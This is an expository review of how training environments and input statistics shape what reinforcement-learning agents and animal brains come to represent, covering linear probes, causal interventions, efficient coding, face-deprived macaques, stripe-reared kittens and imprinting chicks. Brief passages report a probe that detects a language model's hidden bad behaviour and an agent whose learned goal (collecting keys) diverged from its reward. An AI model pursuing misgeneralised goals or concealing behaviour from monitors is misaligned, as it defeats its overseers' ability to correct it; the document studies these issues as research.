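# Which features of a training environment lead agents to represent human-relevant concepts

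## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that lead to a high total. Designers usually base the reward on a task, such as winning a game or collecting objects, and leave out the people nearby, though those people may still affect how much reward the agent gets. When will an agent that trains on an ordinary task in an environment with people in it encode what they want without being told to? This question came out of a 2020 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

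Either answer is plausible. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that an agent of this kind is indifferent to anything its reward leaves out. They also observe that a place where people act already reflects what those people want, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers some of these preferences from the state in which a robot finds the place. An ordinary agent has no such algorithm, so it could pick up people's wishes only as an incidental representation, meaning one that arises from training on some other objective.

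### An agent, its hidden activity and a probe

For example, in the small grid world built for *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020), an agent presses a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated person becomes angry and starts taking them away, which reduces the agent's reward. Another button switches on an electric fence that scares the person off. The fence also reduces the reward, so the agent does best by switching it on only when the person is about to become angry. The agent sees the world as an image and is not told what anger is.

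A neural network turns the image into an action through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes the sums through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's hidden activity. A representation is a pattern in that activity, or in the activity of a brain, that carries information about something in the world.

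To find out whether the hidden activity carries information about anger, a researcher stops the training, records the activity at many moments, and labels each moment "angry" or "calm". A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the activity. In the simplest version, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used to compare the layers of a network, the probe computes

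score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activity values, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, one for each value, and b is a constant. A high score means "angry".

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for answering "angry" changes. The AUC equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen angry moment higher than a randomly chosen calm one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe scores two angry moments at 0.9 and 0.6, and three calm ones at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first angry moment scores higher than all three calm ones and the second scores higher than two of them. The probe therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Plain accuracy is easier to misread because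 a classifier that always answers "calm" is right 90% of the time if the person is calm 90% of the time, even though its AUC is 0.5.

### What to compare a score with

If the probe for anger scores 0.9, we can only judge whether that is high by comparing it with something. Belinkov (2021) discusses the possible comparisons in *Probing Classifiers*, using a hypothetical score of 87.8.

The raw input is an obvious baseline. A network without memory gets all its information about the present moment from the image, so its activity cannot contain more information about anger than the image does. But training can put that information into a form that a small classifier can learn from a few labelled examples. Comparing this classifier with one trained directly on the image shows how much the agent's training helped. If the one trained on the image does just as well, there is no sign that the agent's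 training helped.

An untrained network is another useful baseline, because random weights still turn an image into many mixed features, some of which will happen to help a probe. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal of information from random features.

Neither comparison shows whether the task made the difference. To test that, Wichers trained an agent in the same world but without the loss of reward when the person takes apples. This agent sees the same kinds of images but has no reason to track the person's mood. If a probe predicts the person's anger equally well from both agents, then probably any agent in this world learns useful visual features. A difference in accuracy would suggest that the reward matters.

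A probe can also give a misleading result, because a flexible classifier may memorise its examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for examining networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the real and shuffled scores the probe's selectivity. They recommend simple probes unless there is a good reason to use a complicated one.

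These precautions matter because networks encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both figures dropped to about 63%, which is still above chance, and remained nearly equal.

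In another test, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the experimenters inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, if less well in smaller networks. So a high probe score for anger would, by itself, be weak evidence that the apple task had made anger useful to encode.

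### Decodable, used, pursued

Saying that an agent "has learned" a concept can mean three different things. The concept may be decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the agent's internal activity. The agent may use the concept, so that changing its representation changes what the agent does. Or the agent may pursue the concept, meaning that it acts to bring about what the concept describes.

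*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader". Some philosophers would not call a pattern a representation just because it can be decoded. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the activity bear the information and that the system use it for its task. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the idea across several sciences, raises a similar doubt about whether information deserves the name if it never reaches the rest of the system. The weaker definition given above is practical because it leaves use as a separate claim, which needs its own evidence.

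That evidence comes from intervening on the activity. One method removes the direction that the probe reads:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, so that w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4), with the first number removed and the second unchanged. The network then continues from h′, and the researcher checks whether the agent still switches the fence on at the right time. Another method takes the relevant part of the activity from an angry moment and puts it into a calm one. If the agent then switches the fence on, it was using what the probe found.

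Such tests often give a different result from the probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it labeled statements true or false. They split the model's activity into thousands of components and ranked them by how strongly the probe weighted each one, then separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

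A network can also use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a probe found little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activity at those positions, but replacing that activity no longer changed the answer.

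*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives an example from reinforcement learning. Eleven channels in the network track the location of a piece of cheese in a maze. When the experimenters edited a single channel to mark another square, the agent tended to head for that square. On a measure of how readily the agent takes the path to the chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of finding it.

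Interventions can mislead too. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour may survive the removal of a concept because the network holds the same information elsewhere, and that the removal may also damage other concepts. A swap made just before the output is also weak evidence because, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* notes, the complete state at that point has to carry whatever produces the next output. Intervention is still the stronger method because it tests the link between the activity and the behaviour, which a probe does not.

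A probe is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that detected a language model's hidden bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, and detection is sufficient for an alarm. Wichers hoped to build a better reward from what the agent had learned about the person, which could also start from decoding alone.

An agent can represent a concept and use it without pursuing it as a goal. In the apple world, an agent may encode the person's anger and use it to switch on an electric fence with perfect timing. It does this to keep its apples, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it would prefer the person to be content.

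The reward doesn't determine what an agent pursues either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned no reward. An agent pursuing keys and an agent pursuing chests would have behaved alike during training, so nobody could have told them apart then.

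Testing which goal an agent pursues therefore requires situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, trained most of them on a second target, and then offered each agent pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, and preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

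Behaviour alone is also ambiguous, since an agent may fail to reach something because it is incapable rather than indifferent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no established way to attribute goals to agents, and they combine behavioural tests with probes. Their language model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs while navigating a grid, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects a minor goal or a minor mistake.

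### Four levels of concept

A human-relevant concept is something that people themselves distinguish and care about. That covers a wide range, from a chair to a sense of fairness, and it helps to separate four levels. In the apple world they look like this:

| Level | In the apple world | What a network might encode instead |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The apples | Patches of vertical stripes, which is how the image shows them |
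| Presence of other agents | The person is there | A patch of horizontal stripes |
| Goals | The person is after the apples | The number of apples has begun to fall |
| Preferences or values | How much taking the person will put up with | A count of the apples taken so far |

The right-hand column shows why evidence at one level does not carry over to the next. An agent can detect a person as a shape without treating that shape as something that acts. It can predict where the person will go next without any information about which outcomes the person would most like. Preferences are the hardest to identify, because they rank outcomes that the person is not now seeking and some that never happen. In this small world, the number of apples taken determines anger, so a probe for anger might score well on a network that only counts apples.

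People separate some of these levels very early. Six-month-old infants already distinguish the motion of inanimate objects from the intentional actions of other people, according to research reviewed in *Causality in the human niche* (2025). The paper also suggests that a reward function may not be rich enough to describe human goals and desires, which would make it harder to define the label for a probe at the top level.

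### What about the environment might matter

Environment statistics are the regularities in what a learner encounters: how often things occur, how much they vary, what they occur with and what they predict. Five of them are plausible reasons for a learner to acquire a concept.

- Frequency is how often the thing occurs. An agent that meets an angry person once in ten thousand episodes has little to learn from.
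- Variability is how much the thing changes from one situation to another. If the person always loses patience at the fifth apple, the agent can count to five and needs no notion of patience.
- Redundancy is how far the rest of the input already predicts the thing. A red face and a raised voice both announce the same anger, which gives a learner two ways to detect it but also lets it get by on either one. Redundancy is central to efficient coding, the theory that sensory systems carry as much information as they can with limited resources.
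- The link to reward, or task relevance, is how much knowing the thing changes which action earns the most.
- Hidden information matters under partial observability, the condition in which the current observation leaves out something that the best action depends on. The agent then has to remember or infer it.

In natural settings these features tend to occur together, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. An experiment can vary some of them separately. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks with memory on a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a signal for which arm holds the treasure. It then walks down a long corridor and must turn the right way at the end, when the signal is no longer in view. The experimenters measured, in bits, how much information the memory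 held about the agent's position and the treasure's location. With a corridor of 50 steps, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward, and the best had about 6.5 of a possible 6.67.

They then added quantities that drifted at random and were unrelated to the reward. As training went on, the memory held more information about the maze and less about the drifting quantities. With four such quantities, however, it still held more bits about the drift than about the maze, because there was much more drift to record. Whether information increased or decreased during training depended on its link to reward, but the variability of the irrelevant quantities still had a large effect on how much information about them remained.

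## Early vision: how the statistics of natural images predict sensory codes

The maze experiment suggests that regularities in a learner's input can affect what it encodes even when they are irrelevant to reward. Neuroscientists have studied this effect since the 1950s through the theory of efficient coding. Much of their evidence comes from the first stages of vision, where they can measure both the images that reach the eye and the responses of neurons.

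### Redundancy

Large parts of an image are predictable from the rest. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) demonstrated this by dividing a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells, each white, brown or black. Six people started with a blank sheet and guessed the colour of each cell in turn, guessing again until they were right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but they made between 13 and 26. The errors came mainly where the colour changed, especially where an outline changed direction. Attneave suggested that a major function of perception is to strip away some of this redundancy and describe the scene more concisely.

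In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) made a similar proposal about neurons. He hypothesised that sensory relays, where one set of nerve fibres passes signals to another, recode the signals to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Common inputs should produce few nerve impulses, and rare inputs can produce more. Similarly, a newspaper doesn't report that the sun set last night, because readers already assume it did.

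Barlow illustrated this with a relay that has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose the inputs occur with these frequencies:

| Input | Share of moments | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 70% | Neither fires |
| A and B fire | 20% | X fires |
| Only A fires | 9% | Y fires |
| Only B fires | 1% | X and Y fire |

The input uses 0.5 impulses per moment on average, and the output uses 0.31. No information is lost, because each output corresponds to exactly one input. Y now fires whenever A and B disagree, which is a side effect of using fewer impulses, given how often each of the four inputs occurs.

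### Entropy and mutual information

Attneave and Barlow both relied on Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how unpredictable a message is. A message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average over all the possible messages:

H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If a person is angry in 10% of moments and calm in the rest, independently from moment to moment, their mood has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per moment, because "calm" is usually the right guess.

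Mutual information measures how much one thing tells us about another:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

The mutual information between a stimulus x and the response y of sensory neurons is H(y) − H(y|x), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the response and H(y|x) is the uncertainty that remains once the stimulus is known. *Bayesian efficient coding* treats mutual information as the quantity that efficient sensory neurons maximise.

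Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Attneave's picture could have held up to 6,340 bits, but he estimated that it contained between 34 and 156, which makes it at least 97.5% redundant.

This waste can arise in two ways. Atick (1992) explains in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* that some English letters are more common than others, and that each letter depends on the letters before it. If all 26 letters and the space were equally common and independent, each would carry about 4.8 bits. Their unequal frequencies reduce this to about 4.0 bits, and the dependencies between them reduce it further to about 1.4. A neuron can likewise waste capacity by using some of its responses too rarely, and a group of neurons can waste it by repeating one another.

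### Matching responses to frequencies

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested whether a single neuron produces each of its response levels about equally often. He measured the contrasts in a fly's natural surroundings, meaning how far the light at each point differs from the average. He then recorded how strongly certain neurons in the fly's eye responded to sudden changes in contrast.

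Suppose such a neuron has four distinguishable levels of response. If it divides the range of contrasts into four equal parts, the two middle levels might each occur 45% of the time and the two extreme levels 5% each, because most natural contrasts are small. The entropy of the response is then about 1.5 bits. If the neuron instead places its boundaries so that each level occurs 25% of the time, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four levels. To do this, it has to divide common contrasts more finely than rare ones.

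With many levels, the best response curve is the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, so the response to a given contrast should be proportional to the share of natural contrasts below it. Laughlin found that the neurons' response curve was close to this distribution.

People seem to encode common features more accurately too. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than slanted ones in photographs of both natural and human-made surroundings. Behavioural and neural measurements in the recent study *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* both showed more accurate coding of these orientations. Accuracy can also change quickly. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, another recent study, measured how it changes with prolonged exposure to an unchanging stimulus. The changes fit the idea that the visual system prepares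 for the input it is most likely to receive next.

A match between a code and an environment doesn't show how the match came about. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) note that researchers have long assumed that both evolution and development adapt sensory neurons to the statistics of their input. Laughlin's flies, for example, may have inherited their response curve rather than learned it.

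### Removing what neighbouring pixels share

Laughlin's result concerns single neurons. Nearby points in an image usually have similar brightness, so neurons that respond to neighbouring points tend to carry much of the same information.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have Gaussian brightness (a bell-shaped distribution) with a correlation of 0.9. The information they share is

I = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) = −½ log₂(0.19) ≈ 1.2 bits

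A code that sends both pixels in full sends these 1.2 bits twice. A better code sends the first pixel, x, and then only y − 0.9x, the error in predicting the second pixel, y, from x. If each pixel has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.19 and a typical size of 0.44. Describing the error to the same precision as y takes log₂(1/0.44) ≈ 1.2 fewer bits. If the correlation were 0.5, the saving would be only 0.2 bits.

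Another way to remove the correlation is to send the sum and the difference of the two pixels. The sum has a variance of 3.8 and the difference a variance of 0.2. Whitening also rescales the signals to the same variance, which here means amplifying the difference.

In natural images, the power at a spatial frequency f (the number of light and dark cycles across a given distance) falls roughly as 1/f². Coarse patterns therefore account for most of the variation, and a whitening filter has to boost the fine detail. Many ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain, are suited to this. Each responds to light in a small region, and light in the centre of that region has the opposite effect to light in the surround, so the cell responds mainly to differences in brightness between the two.

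But amplifying differences also amplifies noise. If each pixel has independent noise with a variance of 0.01, the noise in the difference has a variance of 0.02, a tenth of the signal's 0.2. In dim light the noise is larger relative to the signal. If the noise variance is 0.5 per pixel, the noise in the difference has a variance of 1, five times the signal's. The sum, with a signal variance of 3.8, is still usable. An efficient retina should therefore respond to differences in bright light and average neighbouring points in dim light.

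In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) worked out the best filters for different light levels and used them to predict human sensitivity to faint patterns. The smallest visible difference in brightness should grow roughly in proportion to the average brightness for coarse patterns, and with its square root for fine ones. They compared their predictions with measurements of human vision, and Atick, in his review, counts the retina among the theory's successes.

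Recordings from ganglion cells fit the theory less well. In *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016) showed natural movies to salamander retinas and recorded 152 cells. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. Atick and Redlich expected noise to limit the whitening, so this result doesn't refute them.

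More recently, *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* concluded that efficient coding alone cannot fully account for how the retina adapts. The study compared four types of primate ganglion cell under artificial flicker and natural stimuli. The influence of the surround became stronger under natural stimuli, as efficient coding predicts, but in three of the four types this did little to whiten the responses to natural movies.

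### Edge detectors from a sparse code

Whitening removes correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relationship among many pixels. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges and bars at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether an algorithm could learn similar detectors from photographs without labels or a task.

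They described each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at a point, φᵢ is one of the patterns, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The patterns are the same for every patch and only the amounts change. The algorithm looks for patterns and amounts that minimise

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term penalises the loss of information, measured as the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second penalises descriptions that spread activity over many patterns. The constant σ sets the scale of the amounts, and λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy.

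The function S can take several forms, and the simplest is the absolute value, |a|. The amounts (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same sum of squares, 25, but the penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The penalty is therefore lower when a patch is described with a few strong patterns than with many weak ones.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten whitened photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The patterns started out random. For each patch, the algorithm found the best amount of each pattern, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce E. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small, oriented light and dark bands, each at its own position and scale.

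The learned patterns matched real simple cells well but not exactly. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. They also did not account for cells that respond only to motion in one direction, or for the more complicated responses deeper in the visual system. Olshausen and Field note that several other algorithms based on similar principles could give similar results, so the match doesn't show that the brain minimises this particular quantity.

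Two comparisons help to explain where the edge detectors came from. Principal components analysis, a standard method that uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells. Its results looked the same for images with scrambled phases, which keep the pairwise correlations of natural images but lose their edges. Olshausen and Field's own algorithm favoured sparse descriptions, but the training images determined which patterns gave one. It learned single pixels from artificial images made of a few bright pixels, and gratings from images made of a few overlapping gratings.

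An edge often marks the boundary of an object, but it is a simpler concept than an object, and much simpler than a person's goal. The experiment therefore shows that training on natural input with a general objective can produce useful features without a task, but not that such training would produce human-relevant concepts.

### Variability and frequency

Even a common pattern carries no information about which scene an animal is looking at if the pattern is equally strong in every scene. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) tested whether human vision is more sensitive to patterns that vary more across scenes.

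One study used textures made of black and white squares. One simple property of such a texture is how often neighbouring squares match, and others involve relationships among three or four squares. The study measured how much each property varies from place to place in natural images and how easily people detect it in artificial textures. People were more sensitive to the properties that vary more in natural images.

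Some arithmetic shows why this is efficient. An observer who sees only a small piece of a texture gets a noisy estimate of its properties. If both the property and the noise are Gaussian, the information in the estimate is

I = ½ log₂(1 + variance of the property / variance of the noise)

With a noise variance of 1, a property with a variance of 3 gives 1 bit of information, while a property with a variance of 0.1 gives about 0.07 bits. If the brain has limited resources for measuring textures, it gains more information by using them on the first property.

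Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, extended the test to textures with shades of grey. They predicted how strong more than 300 kinds of pairwise correlation would have to be for people to tell two textures apart, with a median error below 13%. Participants had to act on what they saw, so the results concern information they could use, which recordings of neurons alone cannot show.

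Efficient coding can also predict lower sensitivity to more variable signals. Hermundstad and colleagues point out that this happens in the eye, where the main constraint is how much the optic nerve can transmit. The signals with the widest range should be compressed there, as the sum of two pixels is in a whitening code. They propose that the main constraint in the cortex is instead the small number of samples available for judging a complex feature. The theory therefore makes a definite prediction only once researchers have identified the constraint. If they could choose it after seeing the data, the theory could explain almost any result.

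### Barlow's revision

Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that he had been right to draw attention to redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, whereas the primary visual cortex alone probably has about a billion neurons. Because the cortex has far more capacity but receives no new information, redundancy probably increases between the eye and the cortex.

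Barlow's other reason was that compressed codes make learning harder. Suppose an animal has to learn whether a sound predicts food. If the sound occurs in 10% of minutes and food arrives in 5%, the two will coincide in 0.5% of minutes by chance. The animal can recognise a real connection only if it has some estimate of these frequencies.

Ten neurons that are either on or off can distinguish 1,024 situations. But in this compact code each neuron is active in about half of the situations, so no single neuron's activity shows how often a particular situation occurs. In a simple model that Barlow describes, reliable counting takes about as many neurons as there are situations. He therefore continued to favour codes in which few neurons are active at once, as in Olshausen and Field's model, but no longer thought that the brain should keep the total number of neurons low.

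On this view, redundancy is a source of knowledge, because things that regularly occur together often have a common cause. Barlow compares the brain's task to statistical methods for finding a few hidden factors behind many measurements. For example, a red face and a raised voice predict each other because both can come from anger. A learner that models why they occur together might form something like the concept of anger without being rewarded for it.

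Barlow also came to think that the best code depends heavily on what the information is for. Compression is a good choice if the aim is only to send a message, but an animal choosing its next action needs the evidence for each option in a form it can use quickly.

### Predictions for an artificial learner

If efficient coding also applies to artificial networks, an autoencoder or other network that learns to preserve its input with limited capacity should use that capacity to encode things that vary and can't be predicted from the rest of the input. Training it on different images should change its features. In the apple world, it would not need to encode a person who stood in the same place in every image.

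The theory does not determine which information is useful. Atick notes that Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message means. If the apple world also had a lamp that was on or off at random with equal probability, the lamp would provide 1 bit per moment, while a person who is angry 10% of the time provides at most 0.47 bits. A code designed only to preserve information would favour the lamp, although the lamp is useless to the agent and the agent loses apples when the person is angry.

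Information that a code treats as redundant may still be useful. Barlow gave the example of adjusting the pupil's size, which seems to require information about the average amount of light entering the eye. A redundancy-reducing code tends to remove that kind of average.

In his 1961 paper, Barlow also considered whether sensory relays detect "passwords", stimuli with a particular significance for the animal. Frogs snap at small moving objects, and some cells in the frog's retina respond strongly to such objects. Atick suggests that detectors like these, which discard almost everything else, suit animals with very specific needs, while an animal that has to cope with a changing environment does better to keep most of the information. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on one narrow task could do well while discarding whatever does not affect its reward, including most facts about the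 people around it.

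## Monkeys raised without faces, and other altered environments

Researchers can raise young animals in altered surroundings and then examine their brains or behaviour to test whether the animals inherit their sensory code or learn it. If evolution alone had fixed the code, the altered surroundings would make no difference.

### Infant macaques and masked caretakers

Several small areas of a macaque's brain respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These face patches lie in the inferotemporal cortex, which supports object recognition, and appear in similar places across monkeys. Many researchers took this regularity as a sign that the patches are innate.

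Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested this by raising three macaques that saw almost no faces. Laboratory staff wearing welders' masks reared them by hand, played with them several times a day, and gave them toys and furry surrogates that moved when the infants did. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the infants could hear and smell them. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

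The deprivation lasted a year, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by two members of the team (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024). During that time the three monkeys saw faces only in test sessions, which took at most two hours a week. The experimenters showed them no pictures of faces before they were 90 days old.

The team scanned all seven monkeys with functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through changes in the brain's blood supply. In the control monkeys, four or five patches responded more to faces than to objects. In the deprived monkeys, such responses were weak, variable or absent. To check whether a faint but consistent pattern remained, the team correlated response maps from different sessions, leaving out areas that responded more to objects. The average correlation was 0.72 for the controls and 0.02 for the deprived monkeys.

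The deprived monkeys developed areas for things they had seen. All three had strong patches for hands, in roughly the same places as in the controls. These were somewhat larger on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their areas for bodies and scenes also looked normal, as did the map of the visual field across the cortex. The areas where face patches normally form still responded to faces, but less strongly than to hands or objects.

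Inattention is an unlikely explanation. If the deprived monkeys had ignored the faces in the scanner, their primary visual cortex should also have responded less to faces, but it did not.

The experimenters also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The controls' preference for faces appeared before their face patches did.

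After the experiment, the deprived monkeys joined groups of other juveniles and got on normally with them. But Arcaro and Livingstone report that even with this later exposure to faces, the monkeys' face-selective areas never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys. The sample was small, at three animals, but the effect was clear in each.

### How face patches normally develop

In *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017), the team had already scanned four infant macaques that lived with their mothers, at various ages from the first weeks of life to more than two years. At about one month, the future face patches responded more to films of monkeys than to films of traffic or landscapes. But they responded about as strongly when the experimenters blurred the faces into coarse blocks, so the early preference was not for faces as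 such.

Stable face patches appeared at around 200 days. They became selective mainly because their response to objects fell while their response to faces remained strong. Scrambled faces, which keep the local texture and outline of a face but not its arrangement, also activated these areas more than objects did. Livingstone and colleagues conclude that infants probably start with a rough, innate organisation by shape, which experience then refines.

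Arcaro and colleagues propose how this could happen. At birth, the visual cortex already contains maps of the visual field, with separate regions for the centre of gaze and the periphery. An infant learns that faces matter, because faces accompany food, comfort and play, so it looks straight at them. This repeatedly activates the regions for the centre of gaze and strengthens the connections active at those moments, and a face patch forms there. Scenes fill the whole visual field, and the areas for scenes form in regions that represent the periphery.

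This account also covers things that evolution cannot have prepared for. Arcaro and Livingstone describe young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart and developed brain areas for those symbols, again in consistent places. People who can read have an area for text, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions selective for the game's characters.

The experiment does not rule out that the deprived monkeys had innate face patches and lost them through disuse. Arcaro and colleagues leave this possibility open when they write that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of the patches. But even normally reared infants have no clear face patches in their first months, so the deprived monkeys had no fully formed patches to lose.

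Whether infants have an innate tendency to look at faces is more controversial. *Face processing in animal models*, a review, describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after months without seeing any. After they saw either human or monkey faces, they came to prefer that kind. Arcaro and colleagues object that the deprived animals' preference in that study was not statistically significant. Their own gaze data don't settle this, because they first tested their deprived monkeys at 90 days, and an earlier preference could have faded by then.

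### Kittens among stripes

Experiments of this kind began with much simpler features. In *Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment*, Blakemore and Cooper (1970) raised kittens whose only visual experience was inside a cylinder painted with stripes of one orientation. When they recorded from the kittens' visual cortex, they found no neurons that preferred the perpendicular orientation.

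Other laboratories disagreed about the size of the effect. Some of the early recordings reviewed in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* showed no change in the distribution of preferred orientations, and others showed a limited shift towards the orientation the kittens had seen. An electrode samples relatively few cells, so chance could easily account for some of the disagreement. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer studied stripe-reared kittens with optical imaging, which can map a large area of cortex at once. They found that the experienced orientation took up roughly 60% more cortex, a moderate effect compared with the original report.

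Stripes on a wall only partly control the orientations a kitten sees, because they tilt on its retina whenever it tilts its head. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* describes goggles that avoid this problem. The goggles stay fixed to the kitten's head day and night, and their cylindrical lenses stretch everything it sees in one direction.

The goggles had a stronger effect than stripes. In one kitten described in *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, 69% of the primary visual cortex preferred orientations within 22.5° of vertical. That range covers only a quarter of all orientations, so each degree within it had almost seven times as much cortex as each degree outside it. The other 31% still preferred orientations that the kitten had hardly seen.

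*A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* concludes that the cortex is highly modifiable in this way during a period of about six weeks after birth, and that longer exposure then consolidates the change.

These results fit the efficient coding theory. They also suggest that experience adjusts an existing range of edge detectors rather than creating each one separately, since some of a kitten's cortex still responds to an orientation it has never seen, though less than would otherwise.

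### Chicks with one object

Experimenters can control a newly hatched chick's environment more tightly than a monkey's or kitten's because chicks can walk and feed without a parent. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and stay close to it. An experimenter can therefore test whether a chick recognises its object by showing that object beside an unfamiliar one and measuring how long the chick spends near each.

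Justin Wood's laboratory hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60°. In the second week, the experimenters showed the object from that viewpoint range and from 11 new ones. The chicks recognised it from the new viewpoints too, even when the new viewpoint changed the image more than switching to the unfamiliar object used for comparison would have.

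How an object moves and looks affects how well chicks learn to recognise it. In Wood (2016), *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, chicks learned to recognise an object that moved smoothly, but abrupt changes of view impaired their learning. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, review experiments in which chicks that saw an object move too fast formed a representation of it that was distorted in the direction of motion. Surface features also seem to be necessary. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that lived with a moving line drawing for over 100 hours and still could not recognise it.

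Smooth motion could help because successive views usually show the same object, so a learner that encodes successive views similarly will come to group different views of an object together. When the views change abruptly, closeness in time is a less reliable guide to which views belong together.

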